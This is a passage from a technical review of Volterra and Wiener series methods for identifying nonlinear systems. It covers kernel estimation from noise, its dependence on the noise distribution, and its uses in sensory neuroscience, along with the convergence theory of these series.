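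The filter–square–filter system from the previous section shows why the subtraction matters. The diagonal entries of its quadratic kernel are 0.2, −0.05 and −0.025, which sum to 0.125. With noise of variance one, the average output is therefore 0.125, although the system gives zero for zero input. Without subtracting this average, the method would estimate $k_2(0,0)$ as 0.2625 instead of the correct 0.2. A constant in the output does not affect the estimate of the off-diagonal entry $k_2(0,1)$, which is 0.1 either way, because $x(t)\,x(t-1)$ has an average of zero.

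The 1961 method correlated the raw output and so failed wherever two lags were equal. Lee and Schetzen did not consider this a practical difficulty, because an experimenter could measure as close to those points as desired. But Korenberg and Hunter point out that a kernel can be discontinuous even if the system is not, and then the values near the diagonal do not determine the values on it. A squarer followed by a filter is an extreme case because its second-order kernel is zero everywhere off the diagonal. The subtraction in the later formula solves the problem in discrete time.

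Published versions of the formula differ in how they describe the noise. In continuous time the divisor contains the noise power $P$, defined so that the autocorrelation of the input is $P$ times a unit impulse. For samples taken at intervals $\Delta$, the power is $P = s\Delta$. Lee and Schetzen call the same quantity $K$ and state the spectral density as $K/2\pi$ per radian per second. Franz and Schölkopf write the divisor as $n!A^n$ and call $A$ the standard deviation, but the formula is correct only if $A$ is the power, or the variance for discrete samples. For discrete noise with a standard deviation of 2, using the standard deviation instead of the variance would make the first-order kernel twice as large as it should be and the second-order kernel four times as large.

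The method's simplicity made it popular, especially in physiology. *Spike-triggered covariance* explains that, for a neuron receiving white noise, the first-order kernel corresponds to the average stimulus preceding a nerve impulse.

### A linear part that changes sign

Consider the system $y = x + ax^3$, which has no memory. Its Volterra series is the formula itself, with a linear coefficient of 1. To find the Wiener series for noise of variance $s$, write $x^3$ as $(x^3 - 3sx) + 3sx$. Then

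$$y = (1 + 3as)\,x + a\,(x^3 - 3sx),$$

and the first Wiener coefficient is $1 + 3as$. The cross-correlation method gives the same number, since the average of $yx$ is $s + 3as^2$, and dividing by $s$ leaves $1 + 3as$. For $a = -0.1$, the results are as follows.

| Noise variance $s$ | First Wiener coefficient | Share of output variance from the first-order term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 99.9% |
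| 1 | 0.7 | 89% |
| 3.33 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.2 | 4% |

The system is the same in every row. An experimenter would report a nearly linear system that passes its input on if the noise were weak, but a linear part that flips the input's sign if the noise were strong. At a variance of 3.33, a linear analysis would show no relation between input and output, although the input completely determines the output.

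This happens because a Wiener coefficient averages over the input distribution. For Gaussian noise, the average of $x$ times any smooth function of $x$ equals $s$ times the function's average slope. *Single neuron computation* states this identity for several inputs at once. The first Wiener coefficient is therefore the average slope, whereas the first Volterra coefficient is the slope at zero. The slope of $x - 0.1x^3$ is $1 - 0.3x^2$, which is negative when $x$ is further than 1.83 from zero. Only 7% of inputs are that large at $s = 1$. At $s = 4$, 36% are, and the curve falls steeply enough there to make the average slope negative.

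The coefficients depend on the shape of the input's distribution as well as its variance. If $x$ takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$ with equal probability, its variance is one, but $x^3 = x$ and the system reduces to $y = 0.9x$. The first coefficient is then 0.9, compared with 0.7 for Gaussian noise of the same variance, and there is no cubic part to detect. Korenberg and Hunter warn that a binary input can hide part of a system for this reason. For example, a squarer followed by a filter responds to such an input with a constant.

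A Wiener kernel thus describes a system together with a reference distribution. Comparing the kernels of two neurons, or of two neural networks expanded under Gaussian inputs, requires that the inputs had the same distribution, or a conversion to Volterra kernels. For a third-order system, expanding the $G_n$ and collecting terms of equal degree gives

$$h_0 = k_0 - s\sum_i k_2(i,i), \qquad h_1(i) = k_1(i) - 3s\sum_j k_3(i,j,j),$$

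while the second- and third-order kernels are the same in both series. In the cubic example, this gives $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$ at $s = 1$ and $-0.2 + 1.2 = 1$ at $s = 4$, so both experiments recover the true linear coefficient. They can do so only because they also measured the third order. If the system has orders beyond those measured, the converted kernels still depend on the noise.

Carini and colleagues found this dependence in a vacuum-tube audio amplifier. They fitted third-order models with 2,705 coefficients at four noise variances, the largest 64 times the smallest, and tested them on new noise over a wider range. Each model was accurate only near the variance used to fit it. At other variances the error was up to 15 decibels higher, or about 30 times the power. An exactly third-order amplifier measured with ideal noise would have given the same Volterra model at all four variances. The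 researchers attribute the discrepancies to missing orders and memory in the model, measurement noise, and imperfect input noise. They did better by estimating low orders with weak noise and high orders with strong noise, then converting the estimates into a single Volterra model.

Korenberg and Hunter note that if the system is a cascade of a filter, a pointwise nonlinearity and a second filter, each Wiener kernel is proportional to the Volterra kernel of the same order. The noise then changes a Wiener kernel's size, and possibly its sign, but not its shape.

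Orthogonal terms can also be built for other inputs, with a separate series for each. Schetzen (1961), in a follow-up to the first report on the method, treats Gaussian noise whose successive values are correlated. The procedure is to take a hypothetical filter that turns this noise into white noise, find the kernels for the white version, and put the filter back in front of them. *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input* (2026) replaces the Gaussian average with an average over the input's own distribution.

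### How much data the estimates need

Franz and Schölkopf write that estimation usually requires several tens of thousands of input–output pairs, and Carini and colleagues write that accurate estimates often take millions. The cubic example shows how such numbers arise even in a system without memory. At $s = 4$, the standard error of the first Wiener coefficient is about $2.8/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples. Measuring this coefficient, whose value is −0.2, to within 10% therefore takes about 19,000 samples, even with no measurement error.

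The estimator accounts for most of this data requirement. If the researcher knows that the system has the form $bx + ax^3$, two noiseless samples are enough to solve for both coefficients. Cross-correlation needs many more samples because $x$ and $x^3 - 3sx$ are uncorrelated only on average over an infinite recording. In a finite recording they overlap by chance, so each estimate includes some of the rest of the output. Least-squares regression takes the actual overlaps into account. Franz and Schölkopf cite work from 1988 in which regression gave models orders of magnitude more accurate than cross-correlation did. In an example from Korenberg and Hunter with only 500 samples and a memory of 25 steps, a method that orthogonalised the terms on the recorded input reproduced the first-order kernel almost exactly and the second-order kernel with slightly more error. This method also described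 the kernels with 14 decaying exponentials instead of estimating every entry, and Korenberg and Hunter add that exponentials did not always work so well.

Total estimation error grows with the order. If the recorded output contains independent measurement noise of variance $v$, each coefficient estimated from $N$ samples adds roughly $v/N$ to the model's mean squared prediction error. A system with a memory of 20 steps has 20 first-order coefficients, 210 second-order ones and 1,540 third-order ones. With 10,000 samples, errors in the third-order kernel alone would add about 15% of $v$, compared with 0.2% from the first-order kernel. Unmodelled parts of the system's response have a similar effect. Longer recordings help only if the system stays the same throughout, which living tissue may not do. Franz and Schölkopf add that the variance of the estimates also increases with the lag, so the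 method is reliable only for fairly short memories.

Real noise also differs from the ideal because equipment limits its amplitude and frequency range. In a finite recording, the averages of high powers of the signal deviate most from their Gaussian values, which particularly affects the diagonal entries because they depend on these powers. Carini and colleagues avoid the problem by using artificial periodic signals whose averages over one period exactly match those of Gaussian noise up to the required order. Their signal for the amplifier was about 2.1 million samples long.

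Korenberg and Hunter simulated a different departure from white noise. They passed 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise through a short filter, which gave successive inputs a correlation of −0.17 and inputs two steps apart −0.33. The test system was a low-pass filter followed by a squarer. Standard cross-correlation gave a poor estimate of the second-order kernel, and smoothing did not improve it much. A method that corrected for the correlations in the input did far better on the same data. They describe the departure from white noise as slight, but their filter completely removed the lowest frequencies, which a low-pass system transmits, so the test was harsher than the small correlations suggest.

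### Accuracy on average, and what each series can represent

A Wiener series converges in mean square, which means that with enough terms, the squared error averaged over the noise becomes as small as desired. The error for a particular input can still be large. At $s = 1$, the first-order model of the cubic system is $0.7x$, and its mean squared error is 0.06. For an input of 4, it predicts 2.8, while the true output is −2.4. Errors like this hardly affect the average because only about one sample in 16,000 is that far from zero.

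When a system has memory, many ordinary signals are rare in this sense. The probability that twenty consecutive values of white noise are all positive is about one in a million, but any slowly changing signal will contain such runs. Franz and Schölkopf warn that the true response to such inputs may differ drastically from the model's prediction. A change in the noise level alone can cause such errors. On noise of variance 4, the model $0.7x$ has a mean squared error of 7.1, while always predicting zero would give 4.0.

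The Wiener series can represent some systems that the Volterra series cannot, because it only has to be accurate on average. Korenberg and Hunter give the example of a system with a dead zone, whose output is zero for inputs between −1 and 1 and rises with slope one outside that range. The function is flat near zero, so every coefficient of its power series there is zero, and the series predicts zero output for every input. The first Wiener coefficient is the average slope, which equals the fraction of inputs outside the dead zone. This is 0.32 at $s = 1$ and 0.62 at $s = 4$. Higher orders improve the fit.

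Palm and Poggio (1977), in *The Volterra Representation and the Wiener Expansion*, showed that neither the class of systems with a Volterra series nor the class with a Wiener series contains the other, though many authors concluded that the Wiener series is more general. Korenberg and Hunter give the example of a squarer followed by a filter in continuous time. Its Volterra series has a single kernel, but its Wiener series does not exist, because ideal continuous-time white noise has infinite variance and so the squarer's average output is infinite. Sampling the signal in discrete steps removes this difficulty. It does not help with $y = e^{x^2}$, whose power series converges for every $x$, but whose output has an infinite mean square once the noise variance reaches 0.25.

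In practice the distinction matters less, because an experimenter can measure only finitely many orders, and any truncated Wiener series can be converted into a truncated Volterra series with identical predictions. For the dead zone, the result is a polynomial that approximates the system over the range of inputs the noise covered. Noise of a different variance would give a different polynomial.

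## What noise experiments found in sensory neurons

Some of the first biological tests of Wiener's method used the reflex that narrows the pupil in bright light. They were unsatisfactory, mainly because the pupil also fluctuates independently of the light. The method first clearly succeeded in the catfish retina, which the engineer Panos Marmarelis and the physiologist Ken-Ichi Naka studied at the California Institute of Technology. They could control the input precisely, and the cells responded almost identically when they repeated the same noise.

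### The catfish retina

Receptors at the back of the eye respond to light. Bipolar cells carry the signal to the ganglion cells, whose impulses, or spikes, travel to the brain. Horizontal cells spread signals sideways, so that light in one place affects the response to light in another.

In the main experiment of *Nonlinear Dynamic Transfer Functions for Certain Retinal Neuronal Systems* (1972), Marmarelis injected a noisy electric current into a horizontal cell and recorded the firing of a ganglion cell. The noise covered frequencies up to 25 Hz, about twice what the system could follow. Marmarelis repeated the same 35-second stretch of noise ten times in a row, counted the spikes at each moment across the runs to get a smooth firing rate, and used that rate to compute first- and second-order kernels by cross-correlation. Further experiments replaced the current with flickering light. The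 table gives each model's mean squared error on white noise, on a scale where always predicting the average rate scores 100.

| Input | Linear model | Second-order model |
|---|---|---|
| Current into horizontal cell | 43 | 20 |
| Uniform light | 38 | 19 |
| Ring of light | 41 | 21 |
| Spot of light | 45 | 24 |

In every case the second-order kernel removed about half of the error that the linear model had left. These figures are for the kind of noise used for fitting, but Marmarelis also tried other inputs. The second-order kernel for injected current predicted that two pulses 5 to 10 milliseconds apart would reinforce each other and that a pulse would weaken the response to another arriving more than 40 milliseconds later. Experiments with pairs of pulses showed both effects.

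The kernel was also roughly proportional to $h_1(\tau_1)\,h_1(\tau_2)$, the pattern that results when a single filter feeds a memoryless nonlinearity. Marmarelis concluded that the cell responds to changes in its input and then discards the negative part of the result (half-wave rectification), since a firing rate cannot fall below zero.

If the filtered noise in such a system is Gaussian and the rectifier cuts it off at its mean, the best linear model can be calculated to leave 27% of the output variance unexplained, and the best second-order model 3%. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation raises these figures to 44% and 8%. The measured errors of the second-order models are larger, probably in part because ten repetitions do not average out all the variability of the spikes.

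In another experiment, a small spot of light flickered away from the centre of the area to which the ganglion cell responds. With the surroundings dark, the fitted model responded only to changes in one direction. When Marmarelis added a steady ring of light, the model responded to both increases and decreases. The ring moved the point around which the noise varied, and both kernels changed with it.

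Palm and Pöpel (1985), in *Volterra representation and Wiener-like identification of nonlinear systems*, trace a boom in noise experiments during the 1970s to the catfish work. The method was expected to yield the most information from the fewest assumptions, and Lee and Schetzen's version of it ran on widely available computers. Physiologists applied it to the eyes of flies, the hearing of cats, the muscle spindles of frogs and the effect of changing light on a fungus's growth rate. Second-order kernels remained in use long afterwards. *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance* lists studies of photoreceptors, ganglion cells, touch, smell, hearing and the direction-selective behaviour of insects.

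### Cat Y cells and the order of the stages

The most detailed use of a second-order kernel to work out a circuit came from the cat retina. Its ganglion cells include X cells, which respond almost linearly to fine patterns, and Y cells, which do not. In *The Nonlinear Pathway of Y Ganglion Cells in the Cat Retina*, Victor and Shapley (1979) recorded from 93 Y cells in anaesthetised cats. For each cell, they displayed a grating of light and dark stripes and varied its contrast over time as a sum of eight sinusoids with frequencies between 0.2 and 31 Hz.

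With sinusoids instead of noise, second-order responses appear at sums and differences of the input frequencies, like intermodulation in an amplifier. The eight frequencies were spaced so that no sum or difference matched an input frequency, which kept these responses separate from the first-order ones.

In one cell, moving the grating sideways by a quarter of its period reduced the first-order response from a peak of 40 impulses per second to 3 or less, because the light and dark stripes then cancelled over the receptive field, the area in which light affects the cell. The second-order response barely changed. A single nonlinear stage acting on the total light could not have produced that response, because its input would have cancelled too. Victor and Shapley inferred that many small subunits each apply a nonlinearity to their own patch of the image before the ganglion cell adds up the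 results. With $M$ randomly placed subunits, the second-order response should vary by about $1/\sqrt{M}$ as the grating moves. It varied by about a tenth, which suggests roughly 100 subunits.

The kernel then showed what each subunit's signal passes through. For a filter $L_1$, a static nonlinearity and another filter $L_2$, the second-order kernel at input frequencies $F_1$ and $F_2$ is

$$K_2(F_1,F_2) = b\,L_1(F_1)\,L_1(F_2)\,L_2(F_1+F_2),$$

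where a difference frequency corresponds to a negative $F_2$. This is the frequency-domain form of the filter–square–filter kernel. Without $L_1$, the kernel would depend only on the output frequency $F_1+F_2$, and the data ruled this out. Without $L_2$, the response at the sum of two frequencies would be as strong as the response at their difference. The measured responses at differences were usually weaker. Both filters were therefore necessary, and a model with both reproduced the kernel of a typical cell with an average discrepancy of less than one impulse per second.

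The kernel also made it possible to trace a property of the cell to one of the filters. Making the stripes wider or narrower changed which temporal frequencies drove the cell best. Combining 1.9 Hz with itself gives almost the same output frequency as the difference between 7.8 and 3.9 Hz, so $L_2$ must treat the two responses alike. But their strengths depended on stripe width in very different ways, so the cause had to lie in $L_1$, before the nonlinearity. A linear kernel would not have been enough to locate the cause, because swapping two linear filters leaves the overall response unchanged.

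The higher-order responses gave information about the nonlinearity itself. The table shows the total response power of one Y cell at each order, in squared impulses per second, for a grating that produced little first-order response. The last column gives the growth expected if the response at each order came only from a term of that degree.

| Order | Power at 2.5% contrast | Power at 5% contrast | Measured growth | Growth of a pure term |
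|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 17.9 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 2 | 198.5 | 602.5 | 3.0 times | 16 times |
| 3 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 1.2 times | 64 times |
| 4 | 49.2 | 151.6 | 3.1 times | 256 times |

(The percentages are per sinusoid. Victor and Shapley attribute the third-order power to noise.)

In a smooth, weakly nonlinear system, halving the contrast should make the fourth-order response almost disappear relative to the second. Here its power stayed at a quarter of the second-order power. A rectifier with a sharp corner at zero behaves this way, because halving its input halves its output and leaves the shape of the distortion unchanged. Such a function has no Taylor series around the corner. In other measurements, the second-order response remained roughly proportional to contrast down to 1.25% per sinusoid. Keeping the signal small would not have made this system more linear, though it had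 made the Volterra series useful for transistor amplifiers.

### Kernels from the stimuli that precede spikes

Many neuroscientists computed first- and second-order kernels without calling them that. They collected the stretch of stimulus before every spike and calculated its statistics. If the output $y(t)$ is one when the cell fires and zero otherwise, multiplying it by past inputs and averaging over time is the same as averaging those inputs over the spikes alone, apart from a factor for the firing rate. For white Gaussian noise of variance $s$ and an average of $r$ spikes per time step, the Lee–Schetzen formulas become

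$$k_1(i) = \frac{r}{s}\,\big\langle x(t-i)\big\rangle_{\text{spikes}}, \qquad k_2(i,j) = \frac{r}{2s^2}\Big(\big\langle x(t-i)\,x(t-j)\big\rangle_{\text{spikes}} - s\,\delta_{ij}\Big),$$

where the angle brackets average over spikes and $\delta_{ij}$ is one if $i=j$ and zero otherwise. The average in the first formula is the spike-triggered average. The second formula compares the products of inputs before spikes with their ordinary values in the noise. Spike-triggered covariance makes nearly the same comparison, except that it usually removes the contribution of the spike-triggered average first.

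The covariance form is easier to interpret when the stimulus has many components. Each possible stimulus is a point in a space with one dimension per component, and a filter is a direction in that space. Extracting eigenvectors is a standard way to find the directions along which the stimuli before spikes vary more or less than stimuli in general. If a cell passes the stimulus through two filters and fires at a rate proportional to the sum of their squared outputs, positive and negative outputs cause equally many spikes, so the spike-triggered average is zero. But the stimuli before spikes have twice the usual variance along each of the two filters and the usual variance in every other direction, so the covariance reveals both filters.

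The standard calculation relies on a Gaussian stimulus. *Spike-triggered covariance* explains that with other distributions, the variance before spikes can also change in directions that the cell ignores. If all directions are equally likely, however, the variance changes by the same amount in every ignored direction, so these directions can be recognised and a modified calculation remains valid. For a cell with a single filter, the spike-triggered average needs only this symmetry. *Selectivity for multiple stimulus features in retinal ganglion cells* (2006) used covariance in salamander ganglion cells to look for stimulus features beyond the one that the average can supply.

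### Filters that the average missed

The two-filter cell is the textbook model of a complex cell in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A complex cell responds to an edge of a particular orientation whether it is light on dark or dark on light. A simple cell distinguishes the two cases, and its textbook model has a single filter. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, tested both models in 18 simple and 41 complex cells of macaque monkeys. The stimulus was a set of adjacent bars, each randomly light or dark in every frame. The analysis covered the 16 frames, or 160 milliseconds, before each spike.

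One complex cell had a weak spike-triggered average, as the textbook model predicts. The model has two excitatory filters and no suppressive ones, but the covariance revealed seven of each. Stimuli resembling the suppressive filters, in either polarity, reduced the cell's firing. A representative simple cell had three excitatory filters besides its spike-triggered average, and four suppressive ones. Of the 59 cells, 41 had suppressive filters. Complex cells that preferred one direction of motion had especially many, and these filters typically responded to motion in the opposite direction.

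The extra filters could have been artefacts of the analysis, particularly since the bars were not Gaussian. Rust and colleagues therefore turned the filters into films and used them as stimuli for some of the complex cells. One cell responded strongly to the film of its sixth filter, as the model with all the filters predicted, whereas the textbook model predicted a weak response. Adding a film of a suppressive filter to a film of an excitatory one reduced the response, again as the full model predicted.

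The number of filters found is a lower bound, because weak filters can be detected only with enough spikes. The population analysis used an average of about 55,000 spikes per cell, or 229 per stimulus component. A second-order kernel for that many components has almost 29,000 distinct entries, so there were about two spikes per entry. This was enough because the analysis needed only the few directions in which the variance clearly changed, not an accurate value for every entry.

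Rust and colleagues used the second-order kernel to find the filters, then predicted firing with a more flexible model. They combined the outputs of the excitatory filters into one signal and those of the suppressive filters into another, and measured how the firing rate depended on the two. Suppression mostly divided the response instead of subtracting from it, which a second-degree polynomial cannot represent exactly. In cells with suppressive filters, suppression reduced the response to the strongest excitatory stimuli by 63% on average.

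### Why most studies stopped at second order

In the catfish, two orders were enough for many purposes. *Generation and Transformation of Second-Order Nonlinearity in Catfish Retina* (Naka, Sakai and Ishii, 1988) reconstructed a large part of the responses of retinal neurons to noisy light from first- and second-order components. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* (Meyer, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the amount of data required had also limited most practical work with Volterra models to second order. Even second-order models were often possible only with simplified stimuli, such as sounds that varied in time or in frequency but not in both.

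Chichilnisky (2001) also attributes the method's limited practical benefit to the difficulty of interpreting high-order kernels. A second-order kernel can be drawn as a surface over two time lags, as Marmarelis did. A third-order kernel needs three axes besides its value even when the stimulus varies only in time, and an image adds spatial dimensions for each input.

Even a well-measured kernel does not show which cells produce it. From the model of the Y cell, Victor and Shapley proposed that the subunits were bipolar cells and that the nonlinearity arose in amacrine cells, which connect bipolar and ganglion cells sideways. They said that only recordings from these cells could settle the matter. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, describe later evidence that the nonlinearity instead lies at the output of the bipolar cells, which leaves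 the model's order of stages intact.

The filters found by covariance analysis are also ambiguous. For the textbook complex cell, rotating the two filters within the plane they span gives a different pair with exactly the same sum of squares, so no input–output experiment can distinguish the pairs. Rust and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting individual filters as parts of the circuit, although the space the filters span is uniquely determined.

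### From noise to natural scenes

White noise looks like television static, whereas natural scenes change more slowly and contain objects, edges and large areas of similar brightness. In 2005 it was unclear how well models fitted to noise would predict responses to natural scenes. Carandini and colleagues point out that most retinal studies had not tested whether models could predict responses to natural films.

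They illustrate the problem with a ganglion cell from a guinea pig. A uniform spot of light flickered over the cell's receptive field for 100 seconds, and the researchers fitted a cascade of one filter and one static nonlinearity. The model explained 81% of the variance in the response to new noise with the same average brightness and contrast, but they expected its accuracy to "degrade quickly" if almost any aspect of the stimulus changed. At higher contrast, the filter becomes less sensitive and responds over a shorter time. Shapley and Victor had measured such changes in both X and Y cells in *The Effect of Contrast on the Transfer Properties of Cat Retinal Ganglion Cells* (1978). Contrast varies continually in a natural film, so the filter would have to change too. The spot also gave every part of the receptive field the same signal, so it could not show how the cell combines different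 signals from different places.

Even if the cell did not adapt, a truncated series fitted at one contrast would do worse at another, as the models of the vacuum-tube amplifier did. For example, a second-order model of a rectifier that cuts off the noise at its mean leaves 3% of the output variance unexplained at the contrast where it was fitted, and 30% when the contrast doubles. A model that contains a rectifier would be right at both contrasts, which is one reason to prefer a cascade to its kernels.

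A cascade can still fail on natural images if it has the wrong stages. *Testing pseudo-linear models of responses to natural scenes in primate retina* (Heitman, Brackbill and colleagues, 2016) tested a model with a single linear filter, a fixed nonlinearity and feedback from the cell's own spikes. The model accurately reproduced the responses of macaque ganglion cells to white noise, but did not predict their responses to natural images that moved as they would during eye movements. Fitting the model to natural images instead did not solve the problem, so poor filter estimates from the noise were not the only cause. A model with one linear filter at the front could not describe the cells' responses to natural images, perhaps because it lacked subunits like those of the cat's Y cells.

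### A prosthesis for memory

Volterra models had more success in an application that required predictions but not an explanation of the mechanism. The hippocampus, a brain region essential for forming memories, passes signals from area CA3 to area CA1. A prosthesis could bypass damage between them if it used activity in CA3 to predict how CA1 should fire, and stimulated CA1 to match. The predictions only have to be accurate for activity that occurs in the hippocampus, so researchers can fit the model to recordings made during a memory task, without injecting noise.

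Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested a prosthetic in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. The type of model it uses passes the recent spikes of many input cells through low-order Volterra kernels, adds the after-effects of the output cell's own spikes and a noise term, and predicts a spike when the total crosses a threshold. A few smooth functions describe each kernel, which keeps the number of parameters small. This approach goes back to Wiener's use of Laguerre functions.

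The patients saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Electrical stimulation based on the model, delivered while they first looked at the image, improved their performance by 37% on this task and by 35% in a later recognition test. These results are only indirect evidence for the accuracy of the kernels, since a pattern of stimulation might improve memory without exactly matching the activity of a healthy CA1.

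### Deep networks fitted to the retina

To predict responses to natural scenes, researchers turned to models with more stages. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2016), McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted convolutional neural networks to the firing of salamander ganglion cells. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, passes the results through a simple nonlinearity, and sends them to further layers of the same kind. Its first layers therefore resemble the array of subunits that Victor and Shapley had inferred, but the fitting procedure determines the filters.

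On natural scenes, the networks' accuracy came close to the limit set by the cells' variability from one repetition to the next. The networks were much more accurate than single-filter cascades, including versions with feedback from earlier spikes, and transferred better between white noise and natural scenes. They also overfitted less than the single-filter cascades when data were scarce, even though a deep network can represent far more functions.

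A fitted network can still be analyzed with kernels. *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks* trains a network to predict a neuron's activity, then takes the network's first and second derivatives with respect to its inputs, which correspond to first- and second-order kernels. In a comparison, this method handled stimuli other than Gaussian white noise considerably better than direct Volterra fits did. Direct fitting has the advantage of not assuming a network architecture, but the comparison showed that a completely unconstrained fit can perform poorly.

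## When a Volterra series converges

A Taylor series and a polynomial fitted over a range of inputs usually have different coefficients, and they correspond to two easily confused claims. The Taylor series corresponds to the claim that the system equals an infinite Volterra series, and the fitted polynomial to the claim that some finite Volterra model closely approximates the system. Fréchet proved the second claim for compact sets of inputs.

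A smooth limiter shows how far apart the claims can be. The function $y = \tanh x$ passes weak inputs almost unchanged and never exceeds one. Its Taylor series around zero is

$$\tanh x = x - \frac{x^3}{3} + \frac{2x^5}{15} - \frac{17x^7}{315} + \dots$$

At $x = 2$ the true output is 0.96, but the sums up to degrees one, three, five and seven are 2, −0.67, 3.60 and −3.31, and further terms make the swings larger. The cubic $0.86x - 0.1x^3$, however, stays within 0.05 of the limiter for every input between −2 and 2. The best straight line over the same range has a slope of 0.58, so "the linear part" of this system could mean 1 (from the series), 0.86 (from the cubic) or 0.58. Each further odd degree cuts the best polynomial's largest error to about a quarter of its previous value and changes all the coefficients.

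### The gain bound

To find out when the infinite series converges, Boyd and colleagues measure each kernel by the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

$$\|h_n\| = \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_n} |h_n(i_1,\dots,i_n)|.$$

(In continuous time an integral replaces the sum.) If the input never exceeds $r$ in absolute value, no product of $n$ inputs exceeds $r^n$, so the term of degree $n$ is at most $\|h_n\|\,r^n$. Adding up these limits gives the gain bound, an ordinary power series in one variable:

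$$f(r) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \|h_n\|\,r^n.$$

The radius of convergence $\rho$ of the Volterra series is that of the power series $f$, given by $1/\rho = \limsup \|h_n\|^{1/n}$. If the input's magnitude never exceeds some $r < \rho$, the Volterra series converges and the output, excluding any constant $h_0$, has magnitude at most $f(r)$. The remainder after order $k$ has magnitude at most the sum of the terms of $f(r)$ above degree $k$.

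The kernels should be made symmetric, by averaging the weights over orderings, before the bound is computed. Averaging never increases the norm, so it never shrinks the guaranteed range and can enlarge it. For example, weights of 3 and −1 on the two orderings of a product have a norm of 4, and averaging them gives equivalent weights of 1 and 1, which have a norm of 2.

For the limiter, taking absolute values of the coefficients turns the series for $\tanh$ into the series for $\tan r$, which becomes infinite at $r = \pi/2$, about 1.57. Putting the filter $u(t) = x(t) + 0.5\,x(t-1)$ in front lowers the radius of convergence to 1.05, because an input of size $r$ can produce a filtered signal of size $1.5r$. The radius is finite even though $\tanh$ is smooth at every real input, because $\tanh$ is infinite at the imaginary input $i\pi/2$ and a power series converges only as far as the nearest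 such point in the complex plane. Softmax has such points too, because its denominator, a sum of exponentials, can be zero at complex inputs.

Feedback can limit the series in a more physical way. The circuit from the section on kernels, a capacitor in parallel with a slightly nonlinear resistor, obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} + y + \varepsilon y^2 = x.$$

All the entries of a given kernel have the same sign here, so its norm is the size of the circuit's $n$th-order response to a constant input of one. These norms are $1, \varepsilon, 2\varepsilon^2, 5\varepsilon^3$ and so on, and their sum satisfies

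$$f = r + \varepsilon f^2, \qquad f(r) = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4\varepsilon r}}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The square root is real only up to $r = 1/(4\varepsilon)$, so the radius of convergence is 2.5 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The table compares the circuit's settled voltage under constant inputs with the sums of the series.

| Input | True output | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
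| 1 | 0.916 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.915 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 3.06 | 4 | 2.40 | 3.68 | 2.40 | 3.83 |
| −4 | none | −4 | −5.60 | −6.88 | −8.16 | −9.59 |

At an input of 2, the third-order model is off by 0.05, and the gain bound guarantees an error below 0.21. At −4 the equation has no resting voltage, because $y + 0.1y^2$ never falls below −2.5. The voltage keeps falling, speeds up after passing −5, and reaches minus infinity in finite time. A real resistor would stop following the squared law well before then. The series must therefore fail for inputs below −2.5. Since the radius depends only on the size of the input, the series also fails above +2.5, even though the circuit still works there.

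Many systems have a Volterra series that converges for weak inputs. *Expansions for Nonlinear Systems* (1982) gave the first proof for a large class of systems with any finite number of nonlinear elements. Sandberg (1982), in *Volterra Expansions for Time-Varying Nonlinear Systems*, extended the result to systems whose properties change over time. The main condition is that a certain linearised part of the system responds to every bounded input with a bounded output. This kind of theorem guarantees a positive radius of convergence, but it may be too small to cover the signals an engineer cares about.

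### A test that starts from the equations

Computing the norm of every kernel is rarely practical, so later researchers looked for tests that use only the coefficients of a system's equation. Zhu and Lang (2020), in *A new convergence analysis for the Volterra series representation of nonlinear systems*, consider equations that give each output as a polynomial in earlier outputs and inputs. They replace every part of the equation with its largest possible size to get a single equation for a bound on the output, much like $f = r + \varepsilon f^2$ for the circuit. If this equation has a positive solution, the series converges. The test therefore guarantees convergence only up to the input size at which that solution disappears.

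One of Zhu and Lang's examples is a Duffing oscillator, a vibrating mass on a spring whose force includes the cube of the displacement. Their version also has a damping force that includes the cube of the velocity. They drove it with a short burst containing frequencies from 50 to 150 radians per second, scaled by a force $A$. The test guaranteed convergence up to $A = 0.133$ newtons. They then calculated each order of the response up to the thirteenth. The responses got smaller as the order increased at 0.06 newtons, but larger at 0.18 newtons.

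These two checks are consistent with the limit, but the true boundary could lie anywhere between them. At 0.06 newtons, the terms shrink up to order thirteen but could grow at higher orders. The test is also only a sufficient condition, so a series may converge even if it fails the test. Zhu and Lang also took a shortcut by evaluating the bounds only at the driving frequencies, where the response was strongest.

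The new criterion was still less cautious than an earlier one. In the other example, an oscillator whose damping depends on displacement was driven with 4 newtons at 100 radians per second. The new criterion guaranteed convergence, but the earlier one could not. The first-, third- and fifth-order responses were 585, 39 and 9 micrometres. The earlier criterion also gave different answers when the researchers sampled the same oscillator at different rates.

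### What fading memory guarantees

A finite model can be useful where the infinite series diverges, as the cubic fit to the limiter was. But the older approximation theorems guaranteed accuracy only for inputs of finite duration, and only over that duration, so they did not apply to a sine wave that starts and never stops. Boyd and Chua (1985), in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*, removed these restrictions with one extra assumption.

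The assumption is that the system has fading memory. Choose a weight $w(\tau)$ that decreases towards zero as the lag $\tau$ grows, and compare two input histories $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the largest value of

$$|x_1(t-\tau) - x_2(t-\tau)|\,w(\tau)$$

over all lags. The system has fading memory if, for some such weight, making this distance small enough brings the two present outputs as close together as desired. The histories may differ a great deal in the remote past, where the weight is tiny.

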